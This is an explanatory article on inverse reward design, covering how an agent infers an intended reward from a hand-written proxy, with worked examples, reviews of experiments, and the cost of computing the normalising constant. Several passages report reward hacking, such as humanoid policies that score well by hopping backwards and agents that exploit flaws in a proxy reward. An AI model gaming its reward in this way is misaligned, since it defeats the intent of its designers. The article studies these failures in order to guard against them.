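# Inferring intended rewards from designed rewards with deep networks and learned features

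## How a designed reward can serve as evidence

Inverse reward design (IRD) is a method for inferring what the designer of an artificial agent wants from the reward function that the designer wrote. It belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns, largely by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function maps each situation to a score. Engineers usually write it by hand, and the agent optimises it exactly as written, even where it omits something the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent should treat the function as an observation about its designer, made in a particular context.

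The true reward scores outcomes as the designer values them, and nobody observes it. The designed reward, or proxy, is the one the designer writes and gives to the agent. The training environment is the setting the designer has in mind when writing the proxy, or tests it in. IRD takes the designed reward and the training environment as evidence and returns a posterior, which is a probability distribution over true rewards given that evidence.

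*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the designed reward differs from the intended one. Alice wants a program to buy her cheap flights, though she would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. She first penalizes only price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the program picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. She forgot to penalize overnight flights because they never caused a mistake in her test set. Her function works on the flights she tested, but on the next set the program buys a cheap overnight flight.

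### Policies, features and linear rewards

A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state of the world, or the probability that it takes each one. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions written as ξ in the literature.

A feature is a measured property of a state, such as "is grass". Adding up the features along a trajectory gives its feature counts, φ(ξ), a short list of numbers. A linear reward attaches a weight to each feature and sums:

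r(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = (weight 1 × count 1) + (weight 2 × count 2) + …

A trajectory that crosses three cells of grass and no lava has counts (3, 0), and if grass has weight −1 it scores −3. Where chance affects what happens, the expected counts under the policy take the place of the counts themselves. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already used a weighted sum of known features to infer a reward from an expert's demonstrations. The form is still common among rewards that people and programs write. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of systems in which language models write and revise reward code, most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjusted the coefficients. (The benchmark shortens "iterative reward design" to IRD as well, an unlucky clash.)

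### The assumption and the formula

Everything in IRD rests on one assumption about designers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suppose that a designed reward is likely to the extent that it produces truly good behaviour in the training environment. With w for the true weights, the likelihood is

P(proxy | w) ∝ exp( β · E[ w · φ(ξ) ] ),

where ξ is a trajectory of an agent that follows the proxy in the training environment. To evaluate it, one takes a proxy the designer could have written, works out how an agent would behave under it, counts the features of that behaviour, and scores the counts with the true weights. Exponentiating gives a positive number, and dividing by the total for all the proxies the designer could have chosen (the normalising constant) turns it into a probability. Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards: the posterior for any w is proportional to this likelihood times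 the prior probability of w.

The score depends on the proxy's numbers only through the behaviour they cause, so two proxies that lead to the same behaviour in training are equally likely choices. For the same reason, true rewards that agree about every behaviour possible in training fit the evidence equally well, however much they disagree elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. An IRD agent likewise considers what else the designer could have written and whether it would have made any difference in the training environment.

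The designer's rationality, β, measures how reliably the designer picks rewards that produce good behaviour. At β = 0, the designer chooses at random, so the proxy carries no information about the intended reward. In the limit of infinite β, the designer always picks a best available proxy.

### Two routes and some lava

Suppose a vehicle in the training environment has two routes to its goal, a road (grass 0, lava 0) and a shortcut over a lawn (grass 1, lava 0). The designer can choose between two proxies, one that sends the vehicle along the road and one that sends it over the lawn. The true weights on grass and lava are each either −1 or +1, so there are four possible true rewards, all equally likely at the start. Let β = 2. The designer picks the proxy that keeps the vehicle on the road.

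If grass is bad, the road scores 0 and the lawn −1. The exponentials are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−2) ≈ 0.14, so the designer picks the road proxy with probability 1/1.14, about 0.88. If grass is good, the lawn's exponential is exp(2) ≈ 7.39, and that probability falls to 1/8.39, about 0.12.

| True weights (grass, lava) | Prior | Chance of the road proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
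| −1, +1 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| +1, −1 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| +1, +1 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The probability that grass is bad has risen from 0.5 to about 0.88, but the probability that lava is bad is still 0.5. Neither training route touches lava, so its weight is multiplied by zero whichever proxy the designer picks, and the probability would stay at 0.5 for any value of β.

Now the vehicle goes somewhere new, where it can take a clear road or a road with one cell of lava. An agent that plans on the average of the posterior uses a lava weight of (0.5 × −1) + (0.5 × +1) = 0. Both roads score 0, so the agent is indifferent, and it would take the lava road if that road were a few seconds shorter and time counted at all. It would also prefer a cell of lava to a cell of grass, because the average weight on grass is −0.76. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising expected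 reward amounts to planning with the mean reward, which discards the uncertainty in the posterior. An agent that plans on the worst case scores the lava road at −1 and the clear road at 0, so it takes the clear road. They used this kind of planning in their experiments in a gridworld called Lavaland.

Worst-case planning has drawbacks. The agent avoids lava because lava might be bad, and it would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede. Its choice also depends on where zero is set for each feature. Suppose someone measures features relative to the lava road, so that the lava road has counts (0, 0) and the clear road has (0, −1). The roads themselves are unchanged, but the clear road now has a worst case of −1, in the event that lava is good, while the lava road scores 0 for certain, so the cautious agent drives into the lava. To prevent this, *Inverse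 Reward Design* fixes a reference point, such as the starting state or the average behaviour that the proxy produced in training. With the training road as the reference, the agent avoids the lava again.

### How far to trust the designer

In the two-route case, the agent assigns a probability of 0.62 to grass being bad at β = 0.5, 0.88 at β = 2 and 0.99 at β = 5. If the designer made a mistake and grass is actually good, a higher β makes the agent more confident in a false belief.

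Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied this danger for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They proved that the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises if a person chooses suboptimally, but that the true reward remains a best-fitting answer at any β if the person chooses perfectly. Overestimating people's rationality therefore does more harm than underestimating it. Their gridworld simulations supported this, and they recommend erring toward a low β. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for demonstrations. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), most work on comparisons fixes one β for everyone; that paper instead varies β with the expected reliability of each answer. None of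 the three measured β for people writing reward functions. The exponential argument should still apply to them, since the formula has the same form, but we can't use it to choose a value for β.

The best evidence here on how people actually write rewards comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* by Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023). Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. They then asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Each participant set four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty. The intended behaviour was optimal under 83% of the submitted rewards when food and water were in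 adjacent corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues rightly count this as support for IRD, because the rewards worked in some layouts and failed in others, so an agent should not treat them as complete specifications.

Their interviews fit the formula less well. Most participants (83%) had set each state's reward by judging how good that state was by itself, but an agent maximises the sum of rewards over time. One participant's rewards made it optimal for the agent to stand at the water and drink for ever. Errors like this tend to go in the same direction, but β describes only how often a designer misses the best proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list the lack of a model of systematic error as one of their work's limitations.

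The formula also needs a model of the agent, because the designer judged the proxy by what a particular agent did with it. Booth and colleagues found a reward that yielded 232,055 hunger-free steps over training with one deep learning algorithm and 107 with another. Anyone who assumes the wrong algorithm will misjudge what the designer saw. A similar problem may explain a result in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. Of 67 policies trained on a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's hand-designed reward for walking or crawling, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. This was reward hacking in the environment the reward was written for, where IRD assumes that the designed reward works. The reward's designers may never have seen an agent find those behaviours. If so,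 a model that assumes they foresaw a strong optimiser's behaviour will lead to the wrong conclusion from the reward they wrote.

### Designed rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

People also reveal what they want in other ways. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) the evidence is a demonstration, and much recent work uses comparisons, where a person says which of two trajectories is better. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers designed rewards, demonstrations and comparisons. A person picks an option from a set, and the probability of each pick grows exponentially with the true reward of the behaviour it stands for. The three kinds of evidence differ in the set of options and in how each option maps to behaviour.

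| Evidence | What the person chose from | How the choice becomes behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | It already is a trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | It already is a trajectory |
| Designed reward | Every reward the designer might have written | An agent must act on it in the training environment |

For the two routes, a designed reward, a demonstration and a comparison happen to give the same result. Someone who drives the road as a demonstration, or who prefers it to the lawn when asked, also brings the probability that grass is bad to 0.88. When the training environment has no lava, only the comparison can provide evidence about lava, because an experimenter can still show a person a clear road and a lava road and ask which is better. At β = 2, a single answer for the clear road brings the probability that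 lava is bad to 0.88. A method that learns to avoid lava from comparisons may therefore have succeeded because somebody asked about lava, so its success is weak evidence about inference from a designed reward alone.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure how many bits of information a proxy conveys about the true reward. By that measure, the designer's choice in the example conveys about half a bit, all of it about grass. Even that small amount of information is still useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) combines a designed reward with human feedback, and its method recovered near-optimal behaviour from flawed proxies in several environments. In a gridworld, the method failed to do so when it started from a randomly initialised network instead of a designed reward.

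### What the example had for free

The two-route calculation fits on an envelope thanks to four conveniences that larger problems lack.

1. There was a feature for lava. The agent could be unsure about lava because lava had a weight of its own, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues grant that real problems seldom come with ready-made indicators for whatever matters.
2. The true reward was linear in the features. If the features had been the red, green and blue values of each cell's colour, probably no weighted sum would have come close to what the designer wanted.
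3. Planning was cheap. Predicting what an agent would do under each proxy meant reading off one of two routes. Even in their small grid, Booth and colleagues needed between 3 and 11 minutes to train each deep learning agent, and they cut their comparison from 5,196 reward functions to 107.
4. The list of possible proxies was short. A designer who can set each weight to any real number has infinitely many to choose from, and the formula calls for the behaviour under every one.

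Scaling matters because deep reinforcement learning agents, whose policies are neural networks, work from pixels, sensor readings or text, and nobody has such a list of features for these inputs. Examples include the screens of Atari games in *Learning to Play* (2026), the images from a laboratory instrument in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and the prompts and test logs of the coding agent that Marklund and colleagues describe. In robotics, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) notes that an engineer who knows the positions of the target and the objects can build a reward from them, but an engineer who has only camera images must build it from the robot's own position and the initial set-up.

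## Early experiments without labelled features

The first paper on IRD already included experiments without a feature for lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built Lavaland, a gridworld with four kinds of terrain: target, dirt, grass and lava. A robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. Its designer, Alice, has in mind a training map with no lava. The experimenters measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava on test maps with lava. Their four conditions differ in what the robot observes and in how the proxy scores it.

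| Condition | What the robot observes in each cell | What the proxy is |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A label for each terrain, lava included | Weights on the labels |
| Reward hacking | Three labels from each of two sensors; at test time, lava looks like grass to one and like a target to the other | Weights on the labels |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers | A linear function of the 50 numbers |
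| Classifier outputs | 50 numbers | Weights on the outputs of a terrain classifier |

In the last two conditions the terrain is latent, so the robot never observes it directly. Each terrain has its own 50-dimensional Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and each cell's 50 numbers are drawn at random from the distribution for its terrain. The experimenters made the raw-observation proxy by fitting a linear regression to 1,000 samples of target, dirt and grass, which they assigned the values +1, +0.1 and −0.2. For the classifier proxy, they assigned the same three values to the classifier's outputs. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. A designed reward served as the evidence in every condition, although no person designed it, and in the two labelled conditions the experimenters drew the proxy at random.

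### Raw observations and classifier outputs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the IRD agent did essentially as well with raw observations as with labels. Every method did much worse with the classifier. The paper shows the rates only in bar charts, with the axis marked up to 0.4 for the labelled conditions and up to 0.8 for the latent ones, so comparing bar heights alone makes the latent results look better than they are.

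A sensor with two readings, greenness and heat, is enough to explain the success with raw observations. Suppose the readings are (0, 0) for dirt, (1, 0) for grass and (0.5, 1) for lava, and the agent knows that the weight on greenness is −0.3. Nothing in the training map is hot, so a regression has no data about the weight on heat and may leave it at zero. A robot that takes this proxy literally scores lava at −0.15 and grass at −0.3, so it prefers lava. For an IRD agent, the weight on heat stays as uncertain as the weight on lava did in the two-route example. If the prior allows weights from −1 to 1, a cell of lava could be worth anything between −1.15 and 0.85, so a worst-case planner avoids it.

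This kind of doubt is much greater with fifty numbers. The average readings of the three training terrains constrain the reward in at most three directions, so the training map provides little evidence about at least 47 others. Unless lava's average reading is a weighted sum of those three, part of it lies in these other directions, and the inferred rewards assign lava different values. So the agent avoids lava because lava is unlike anything in the training map, not because the agent has learned anything about lava in particular.

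The set-up also made a linear reward a safe assumption. The four terrains' average readings in 50 dimensions are almost never weighted sums of one another, so some set of weights will almost always give the terrains any desired average scores. The same isn't true of colour values. On the paper's maps, targets are yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Pure yellow on a screen is pure red plus pure green, so any weighted sum of the red, green and blue values gives a target the combined score of lava and grass. If lava and grass are both bad, the target must be bad too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give colour values as an example of a case where the prior probably contains no reasonable approximation to the true reward.

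The classifier had no class for lava, so it labelled each lava cell as target, dirt or grass, and a target cell was worth ten times as much as a dirt cell. A map of 100 cells would have five lava cells. If the classifier assigned each of these to one of its three classes independently and at random, there would be an 87% chance that it labelled at least one as a target. One such cell can be enough to lead a robot into lava if it optimizes the proxy reward literally.

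IRD performed worse for a different reason. The agent had to find linear weights that reproduced the proxy's behaviour and also work out how far those weights could vary. Finding the weights was hard because the behaviour came from planning over classified terrain, and a classifier's output is a nonlinear function of the observations. It was much easier when the proxy was linear in the raw observations. This is a problem for scaling up IRD, because engineers who work with cameras very often put a classifier between the image and the reward.

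The robot avoided lava partly because of its planner, which drew several samples of the reward weights from the posterior and scored each step of a route by the sample that rated that step lowest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also tried scoring each whole route by its single worst sample. This was substantially less robust, and they suspect the sampling was to blame. When each step is scored separately, one sample that gives lava a low reward is enough to keep the robot off it, but over a whole route a single sample has to represent the worst case for every kind of cell at once. They compared the two methods on the two labelled conditions before the main experiment, and this helped them choose the planner. The latent conditions played no part in that choice, so the raw-observation result is a slightly cleaner test.

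The inference was still limited to small problems. Even with a rough approximation to the normalising constant, it required solving a planning problem for the rewards it considered, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a bottleneck. They proposed using agent models that plan approximately to extend the method to more complex environments.

### Nonlinear rewards from linear answers

A year later, Mindermann and colleagues dropped the assumption that the true reward is linear. Their method, Active IRD, replaces the single designed reward with a series of queries. In one kind of query, the designer picks the best of a few reward functions. In the other, the designer sets the weights of one or a few features while the program fixes the rest. After each answer, the method updates the posterior using the IRD formula. The evidence is still a designed reward, but the designer chooses it from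 a much smaller set than in ordinary IRD.

They tested the method on a flight-shopping task with 100 flights and on a 10 × 10 gridworld with 20 hot and cold objects. Each task had 20 features. The agent considered a million candidate rewards, few enough that it could compute the posterior exactly. A program answered 20 queries in the designer's place. The main measure was regret, the true reward the agent loses by not acting optimally, averaged over 100 environments it had not seen.

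In the nonlinear test, the true reward was quadratic, so it could depend on products of features as well as on the features themselves. The queries still offered only linear rewards. This can work because the IRD formula depends on a proxy only through the behaviour it causes, and the true reward can be any function that scores behaviour. Suppose Alice accepts a stop or an overnight flight, but not a stop in the middle of the night. No weighted sum of stops and overnight legs can express that preference. She can still choose between two weighted sums, one that makes the program book the overnight flight with a stop and one that makes it book an expensive daytime flight. Her choice is evidence about how she values the combination.

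When the agent allowed for quadratic rewards, queries about single features worked well and beat both randomly chosen queries and full IRD. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, its posterior had low entropy (it assigned nearly all the probability to a few candidates), but its regret in the test environments was high.

Bayes' rule makes this outcome likely whenever the true reward is not among the candidates, because the candidates' probabilities must still add up to one. For example, suppose two linear candidates start out equally probable and each query has two options. If one candidate gives the designer's actual answers a typical probability of 0.45 and the other gives them 0.36, then after 20 answers the first has about 99% of the posterior. It predicts the designer's answers worse than a coin toss would, but it gets most of the posterior because the other candidate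 predicts them even less well.

This is the worst kind of error for a cautious planner, because pessimism protects an agent only where the inferred rewards disagree, and here they agree. A narrow posterior over linear rewards of pixels would therefore be little evidence that the inferred rewards are correct, though a wide one might be reassuring.

The positive result also has limits. The simulated designer chose answers by exactly the formula that the agent used to interpret them, with the same β of 0.5, and the agent's list always included the true reward. A random list of a million quadratic rewards would be very unlikely to contain anything close to a real designer's preferences unless someone added it deliberately. Twenty weights have about a million possible combinations of signs, so a million candidates is roughly one per combination. But a quadratic reward on twenty features has 210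 weights, one for each pairwise product, counting squares, and these have about 10^63 possible combinations of signs.

### People tuning a robot arm

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, had people set the weights. Designers usually look for one reward that works in every training environment, and a change that corrects the behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate reward for each environment instead. They treated each as independent evidence, so that the posterior for w is proportional to

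P(w) × P(proxy 1 | w, environment 1) × P(proxy 2 | w, environment 2) × …

with the usual IRD likelihood in every factor.

In the robot study, 60 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk tuned rewards for a simulated seven-joint Jaco arm moving around a table, a vase and a person. They used sliders to set four weights, three on closeness to the person's head, the person's torso and the vase, and one on distance from the table. Each participant wrote one reward for all the environments and also a separate reward for each environment.

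Separate rewards took less time to design than a single joint reward (F(1,59) = 10.97, p < 0.01) and led to lower regret in new environments (F(1,59) = 38.66, p < 0.0001). The advantage in regret remained when Ratner and colleagues also applied IRD to the joint reward (F(1,59) = 54.68, p < 0.0001), so treating a reward as evidence does not fully explain it. In a companion gridworld study with 30 people, applying IRD to the joint reward lowered its regret, though separate rewards still did better. Comparing the joint reward with and without IRD comes closest to isolating what IRD adds when a human has chosen the weights.

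The paper's headline figures, which average the arm and gridworld studies, are 51.4% less time, 69.8% less regret and an 84.6% higher rating for ease of use. In the gridworld study the mean rating rose 134%, from 2.35 to 5.49, so the rise for the arm must have been well below 84.6%, or about 36% if the headline figure is a plain average of the two studies.

In further gridworld studies with five possible terrains, separate rewards had the clearest advantage when each environment contained three or four terrains. When every environment contained all five, the designer had to weigh all of them against each other each time, and the two methods performed about equally. They also performed about equally with only two terrains per environment, where the trade-offs are easy.

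The arm study moved IRD from a grid to continuous motion, but used fewer features than most of the gridworlds. Participants also saw the desired trajectory and tried to reproduce it, so they did not have to work out what they wanted. Because the robot planned on the average of the posterior, the results concern how well a reward carries over to new arrangements of familiar objects. They provide no evidence about whether the robot would be cautious around an object that nobody had anticipated.

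### New environments and late features

Active IRD cannot learn the weight of a feature that is absent from its training environment. A query can force a choice between two unattractive behaviours, but if the map has no lava, neither behaviour involves lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest designing the environments as well as the queries.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, inferred the intended reward from designed rewards for a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane. After each designed reward, their program searches for the road layout where it expects the designer's next reward to be most informative about the true reward, and asks for a reward that works there too. Some of the layouts it found looked harmless, including a nearly empty road with two other cars where the current reward made the car crash. He and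 Dragan also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. Rewards designed with this method led to fewer violations on seven checks, such as collisions or leaving the track, than rewards designed on random or visibly difficult layouts.

The car's reward was a weighted sum of six hand-built features. Closeness to another car, for instance, was a Gaussian bump centred on that car. If the designer notices that something is missing, she can add a feature, and the program then recomputes the posterior from all her earlier rewards using the longer list of features. A person still has to see the failure and think of the feature that explains it.

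Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, applied Active IRD to batches of 12 × 12 gridworlds, again with linear rewards and simulated answers. The designer answers the same query separately in every environment of a batch, and the posterior from one batch becomes the prior for the next. With a single environment, the agent performed close to the optimum after about 50 queries but never fully identified the true reward. With batches, it identified the true reward after 10 to 30 updates of the posterior, depending on the size and number of the batches, and each update required its own answer from the designer. Liampas also tried using a single answer for the whole batch, but the posterior did not converge on any reward.

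In a further experiment, each of six batches introduced new features. The agent needed about 40 updates to reach optimal performance, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. Liampas concludes that the method adapts quickly to unforeseen features. But the agent's list included these features from the beginning, and the experiment held their values at zero until their batch arrived. This matches the easy version of Lavaland, where the robot has a label for lava but has not yet met any. If a robot's sensors register nothing unusual about a hazard, the robot has no weight for that hazard to be uncertain about, and training on more batches would not add one.

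The figure of 40 updates is also a little puzzling. Each batch had five environments and two queries, which makes ten updates, so 40 updates cover only the first four batches. If features were still being added until the sixth batch, as in the schedule Liampas describes, it is unclear how the agent could already have been behaving optimally.

Liampas's agent planned cautiously while it learned. The best of the four planners he tried subtracted the variance of each state's reward from its average. While the agent was still very uncertain, the reward of its plans varied across the posterior roughly half as much as the reward of plans that maximised the average alone. Under two more cautious settings, one that took the worst of 100 sampled rewards and one that multiplied the variance by 100, the robots tended to stay near their starting point.

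### Has anyone run IRD on images?

None of these agents worked from an image. The Lavaland robot came closest, with 50 numbers drawn from Gaussian distributions. These numbers have no shapes, shadows or changes of viewpoint, and they suit a linear reward far better than pixels do.

Four arXiv searches and one web search on 6 December 2026 found no study that infers a posterior over neural-network rewards from a designed reward on image input. The searches did not cover the full text of theses or target workshop papers separately, so an obscure attempt may exist. Other work does infer reward posteriors for visual control tasks. For example, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) infers them from people's preferences over demonstrations.

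The definition of IRD does not rule out images. He and Dragan define their problem so that the unknown weights may belong to a neural network that reads raw input, although they tested only the six driving features. Mindermann and colleagues write that their method could in principle infer neural rewards, for instance if all the candidates shared every layer but the last. The difficulty is the amount of computation, since He and Dragan's program already has to plan for every sampled reward in every layout it considers. They managed this with a fast, gradient-based planner that runs on many problems at once, but it needs differentiable dynamics and rewards. They consider it intractable to simply replace the planner with reinforcement learning, and they leave open how to combine the two efficiently.

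Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) ran into the same problem in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. Their method takes two conflicting reward functions, one of which may itself be inferred, and returns a distribution over rewards that fit mixtures of the two behaviours. It draws each sample by simulating trajectories under both rewards and running IRL on them. This was feasible in their toy cooking gridworld with linear rewards. In a realistic environment, a deep IRL algorithm could perform the inference, but a full training run for every sample might require too much computation. They suggest that Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over their weights, might avoid this, and leave the attempt to future work.

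## Why the probabilities are hard to compute

The computation that has kept IRD away from images comes mostly from one quantity, the normalising constant in the likelihood. In the two-route example it was a sum of two numbers. In general it is

Z(w) = ∫ exp( β · w · φ(p) ) dp,

where p runs over every proxy the designer could have written, and φ(p) stands for the expected feature counts of an agent that follows p in the training environment. If φ̃ stands for the feature counts of the proxy that the designer did write, Bayes' rule gives

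P(w | proxy) = [ exp( β · w · φ̃ ) / Z(w) ] × P(w) / P(proxy).

The last term, P(proxy), is a second normalising constant, which makes the probabilities of all the possible true rewards add up to one. It is easy to confuse with Z(w), the integral over proxies. One reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did so, and changed the score after a clarification. Computing Z(w) requires a planning problem or a training run for every proxy in the integral, while P(proxy) requires no additional planning, as Mindermann and colleagues point out.

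Without Z(w), the posterior would depend on the zero point chosen for the features. In the two-route example, the road has feature counts of zero, so exp(β · w · φ̃) equals 1 for all four true rewards. The posterior would then equal the prior, and the agent would learn nothing about grass. If features were measured relative to the lawn instead, the road's grass count would be −1, and the agent, still without Z(w), would put the probability that grass is bad at 0.98. With Z(w), the probability is 0.88 in both cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that adding a fixed amount to every trajectory's features leaves the IRD posterior unchanged.

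### Doubly intractable

With a finite list of candidate rewards, a program can compute P(proxy) by adding up the list. When the weights can be any real numbers, statisticians usually turn to Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples from a posterior by means of a random walk. The best-known version, Metropolis-Hastings, works like this:

1. Start at some candidate reward w.
2. Propose a nearby candidate w′.
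3. Divide the posterior probability of w′ by that of w.
4. Move to w′ if the ratio is above 1. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, or else stay at w.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In the long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. For IRD, the ratio in step 3 is

[ exp( β · w′ · φ̃ ) × P(w′) ] / [ exp( β · w · φ̃ ) × P(w) ] × Z(w) / Z(w′).

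P(proxy) cancels because it is the same for both candidates, but Z(w) and Z(w′) remain because they differ. Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2012), in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, call such a posterior doubly intractable because an exact answer would take infinitely many steps, each requiring an infeasible computation.

The classic cases come from statistics and physics. *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Haran, Kang and Park, 2026) gives the example of the Ising model of magnetism, where 300 particles with two states each have more than 2 × 10^90 configurations. No computer can sum over them all, but scoring any one of them takes almost no time. The sum in IRD is harder to compute because a single term may require training an agent.

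### Sampling the designer's alternatives

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested two approximations in Lavaland. The first, Sample-Z, replaces the integral with a finite sum. The program draws N proxies at random, plans for each in the training environment and records the feature counts φ₁ to φ_N. For any candidate w, it estimates Z(w) by summing exp(β · w · φᵢ) over the N samples.

The feature counts depend on the proxies, not on the candidate w, so the program can compute them once and reuse them for every candidate, as Mindermann and colleagues did with cached trajectories. Evaluating another candidate then takes only N dot products of short vectors. Ratner and colleagues used the same kind of estimate with Metropolis sampling for their robot arm. They drew proxies from a four-dimensional unit cube and planned one trajectory for each. He and Dragan combined the estimate with a particle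 filter, which keeps a set of candidate rewards, weights each by its likelihood and redraws the set according to the weights. All of this work uses designed rewards as evidence.

Sample-Z assumes that the sample contains the alternatives that matter. Suppose a candidate reward gives one behaviour a score of 10 and everything else 0, one random proxy in 1,000 produces that behaviour, and β is 1. The average of the exponentials is then 0.999 + 0.001 × e^10, or about 23, and nearly all of it comes from the rare proxies. A sample of 100 proxies has a 90% chance of missing them all, which would make the estimate 1. If the designer's own proxy did not produce the valued behaviour, the candidate should be much less likely, because a designer who wanted that behaviour would probably have written a different proxy. The faulty estimate instead makes the candidate's likelihood about 23 times too high.

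The number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that about exp(D) samples from one distribution are necessary and sufficient to estimate an average under another, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. Sample-Z draws proxies at random to estimate an average over the proxies that a designer with true reward w would tend to choose. Divergences add across independent dimensions, so sample sizes multiply. If the designer's preferences narrow each weight to half its range, the estimate takes about 2^d samples for d weights, which is 16 for Ratner's four weights, 64 for He and Dragan's six, and about 10^15 for Lavaland's 50 raw observations. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) finds that the two distributions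 also move apart as the observations become less noisy. A high β has the same effect in IRD, so a more reliable designer's choice is more informative but makes the probabilities harder to compute.

The program needs fewer proxies than these figures suggest when many proxies cause the same behaviour. The two-route example would need only two proxies even if the reward had a thousand weights, provided that the vehicle still had only two routes and the program knew how often each arose. Mindermann and colleagues relied on this redundancy when they sampled a pool of 100 proxies, reasoning that the pool would still produce most of the possible behaviours. It is unclear how much this would help with a neural-network reward. In a draft of the IRD paper, quoted by a reviewer, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that with high-dimensional features "most random reward functions are uninteresting".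 A thousand networks with random weights might all produce agents that wander aimlessly, and the sum would then contain none of the alternatives that a designer would seriously consider.

### Adding the candidate's own term

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to include the candidate w itself as an extra proxy in the sum. An agent that optimises w scores about as high under w as any agent can, so this term keeps the estimate from leaving out the best alternative altogether.

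Hadfield-Menell and colleagues misprint the formula for this extra term in both the preprint and the conference version of their paper. The preprint gives it as w · φ_w, where φ_w is the feature counts of an agent that optimises w. This has no exponential and can be negative, so it could produce a negative probability. The conference version gives exp(w · φ_w), which is always positive but lacks the β that multiplies every other exponent. To match the definition of Z(w), the term should be exp(β · w · φ_w). The two exponential forms agree when β = 1, but if β is 5 and w · φ_w is 2, the conference version gives 7.4 and the corrected version gives about 22,000.

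Even the consistent version is biased. In the example with the rare behaviour, adding the candidate to a sample of 100 raises the estimated average from 1 to about 219, when the correct value is 23. This changes the likelihood from 23 times too high to almost ten times too low, because a proxy that should make up a thousandth of the sample now makes up a hundredth.

The extra term also undoes the benefit of caching, because φ_w depends on the candidate and the program must plan again for every candidate that the random walk proposes. This adds little computation in a small grid, but with deep reinforcement learning it could take more than everything else combined. It would take less computation to add the term for the designer's actual proxy, exp(β · w · φ̃), which the program has already computed. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025)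 does the equivalent for demonstrations, adding the observed trajectory's term to a sum over other trajectories. This keeps the estimated likelihood below 1, but it does not help find better alternatives that the sample has missed.

### Turning a proxy into demonstrations

The second approximation, MaxEnt-Z, integrates over trajectories instead of proxies:

Z(w) = ( ∫ exp( w · φ(ξ) ) dξ )^β.

The expression in brackets is the normalising constant of maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that applies the exponential choice formula to demonstrated trajectories. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' interpretation, the program trains an agent on the proxy in the training environment, measures the agent's feature counts, and runs IRL as if it had observed β demonstrations with those counts. The number of demonstrations is higher when the program treats the designer as more reliable.

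The evidence is still a designed reward, since no person has provided demonstrations. But converting the reward into simulated demonstrations, which takes one training run, makes it possible to apply any IRL method, including methods with neural networks. Good results with human demonstrations may not carry over. If the agent exploits a flaw in the proxy during training, the simulated demonstrations will include the exploit, and IRL will infer that the designer wanted it.

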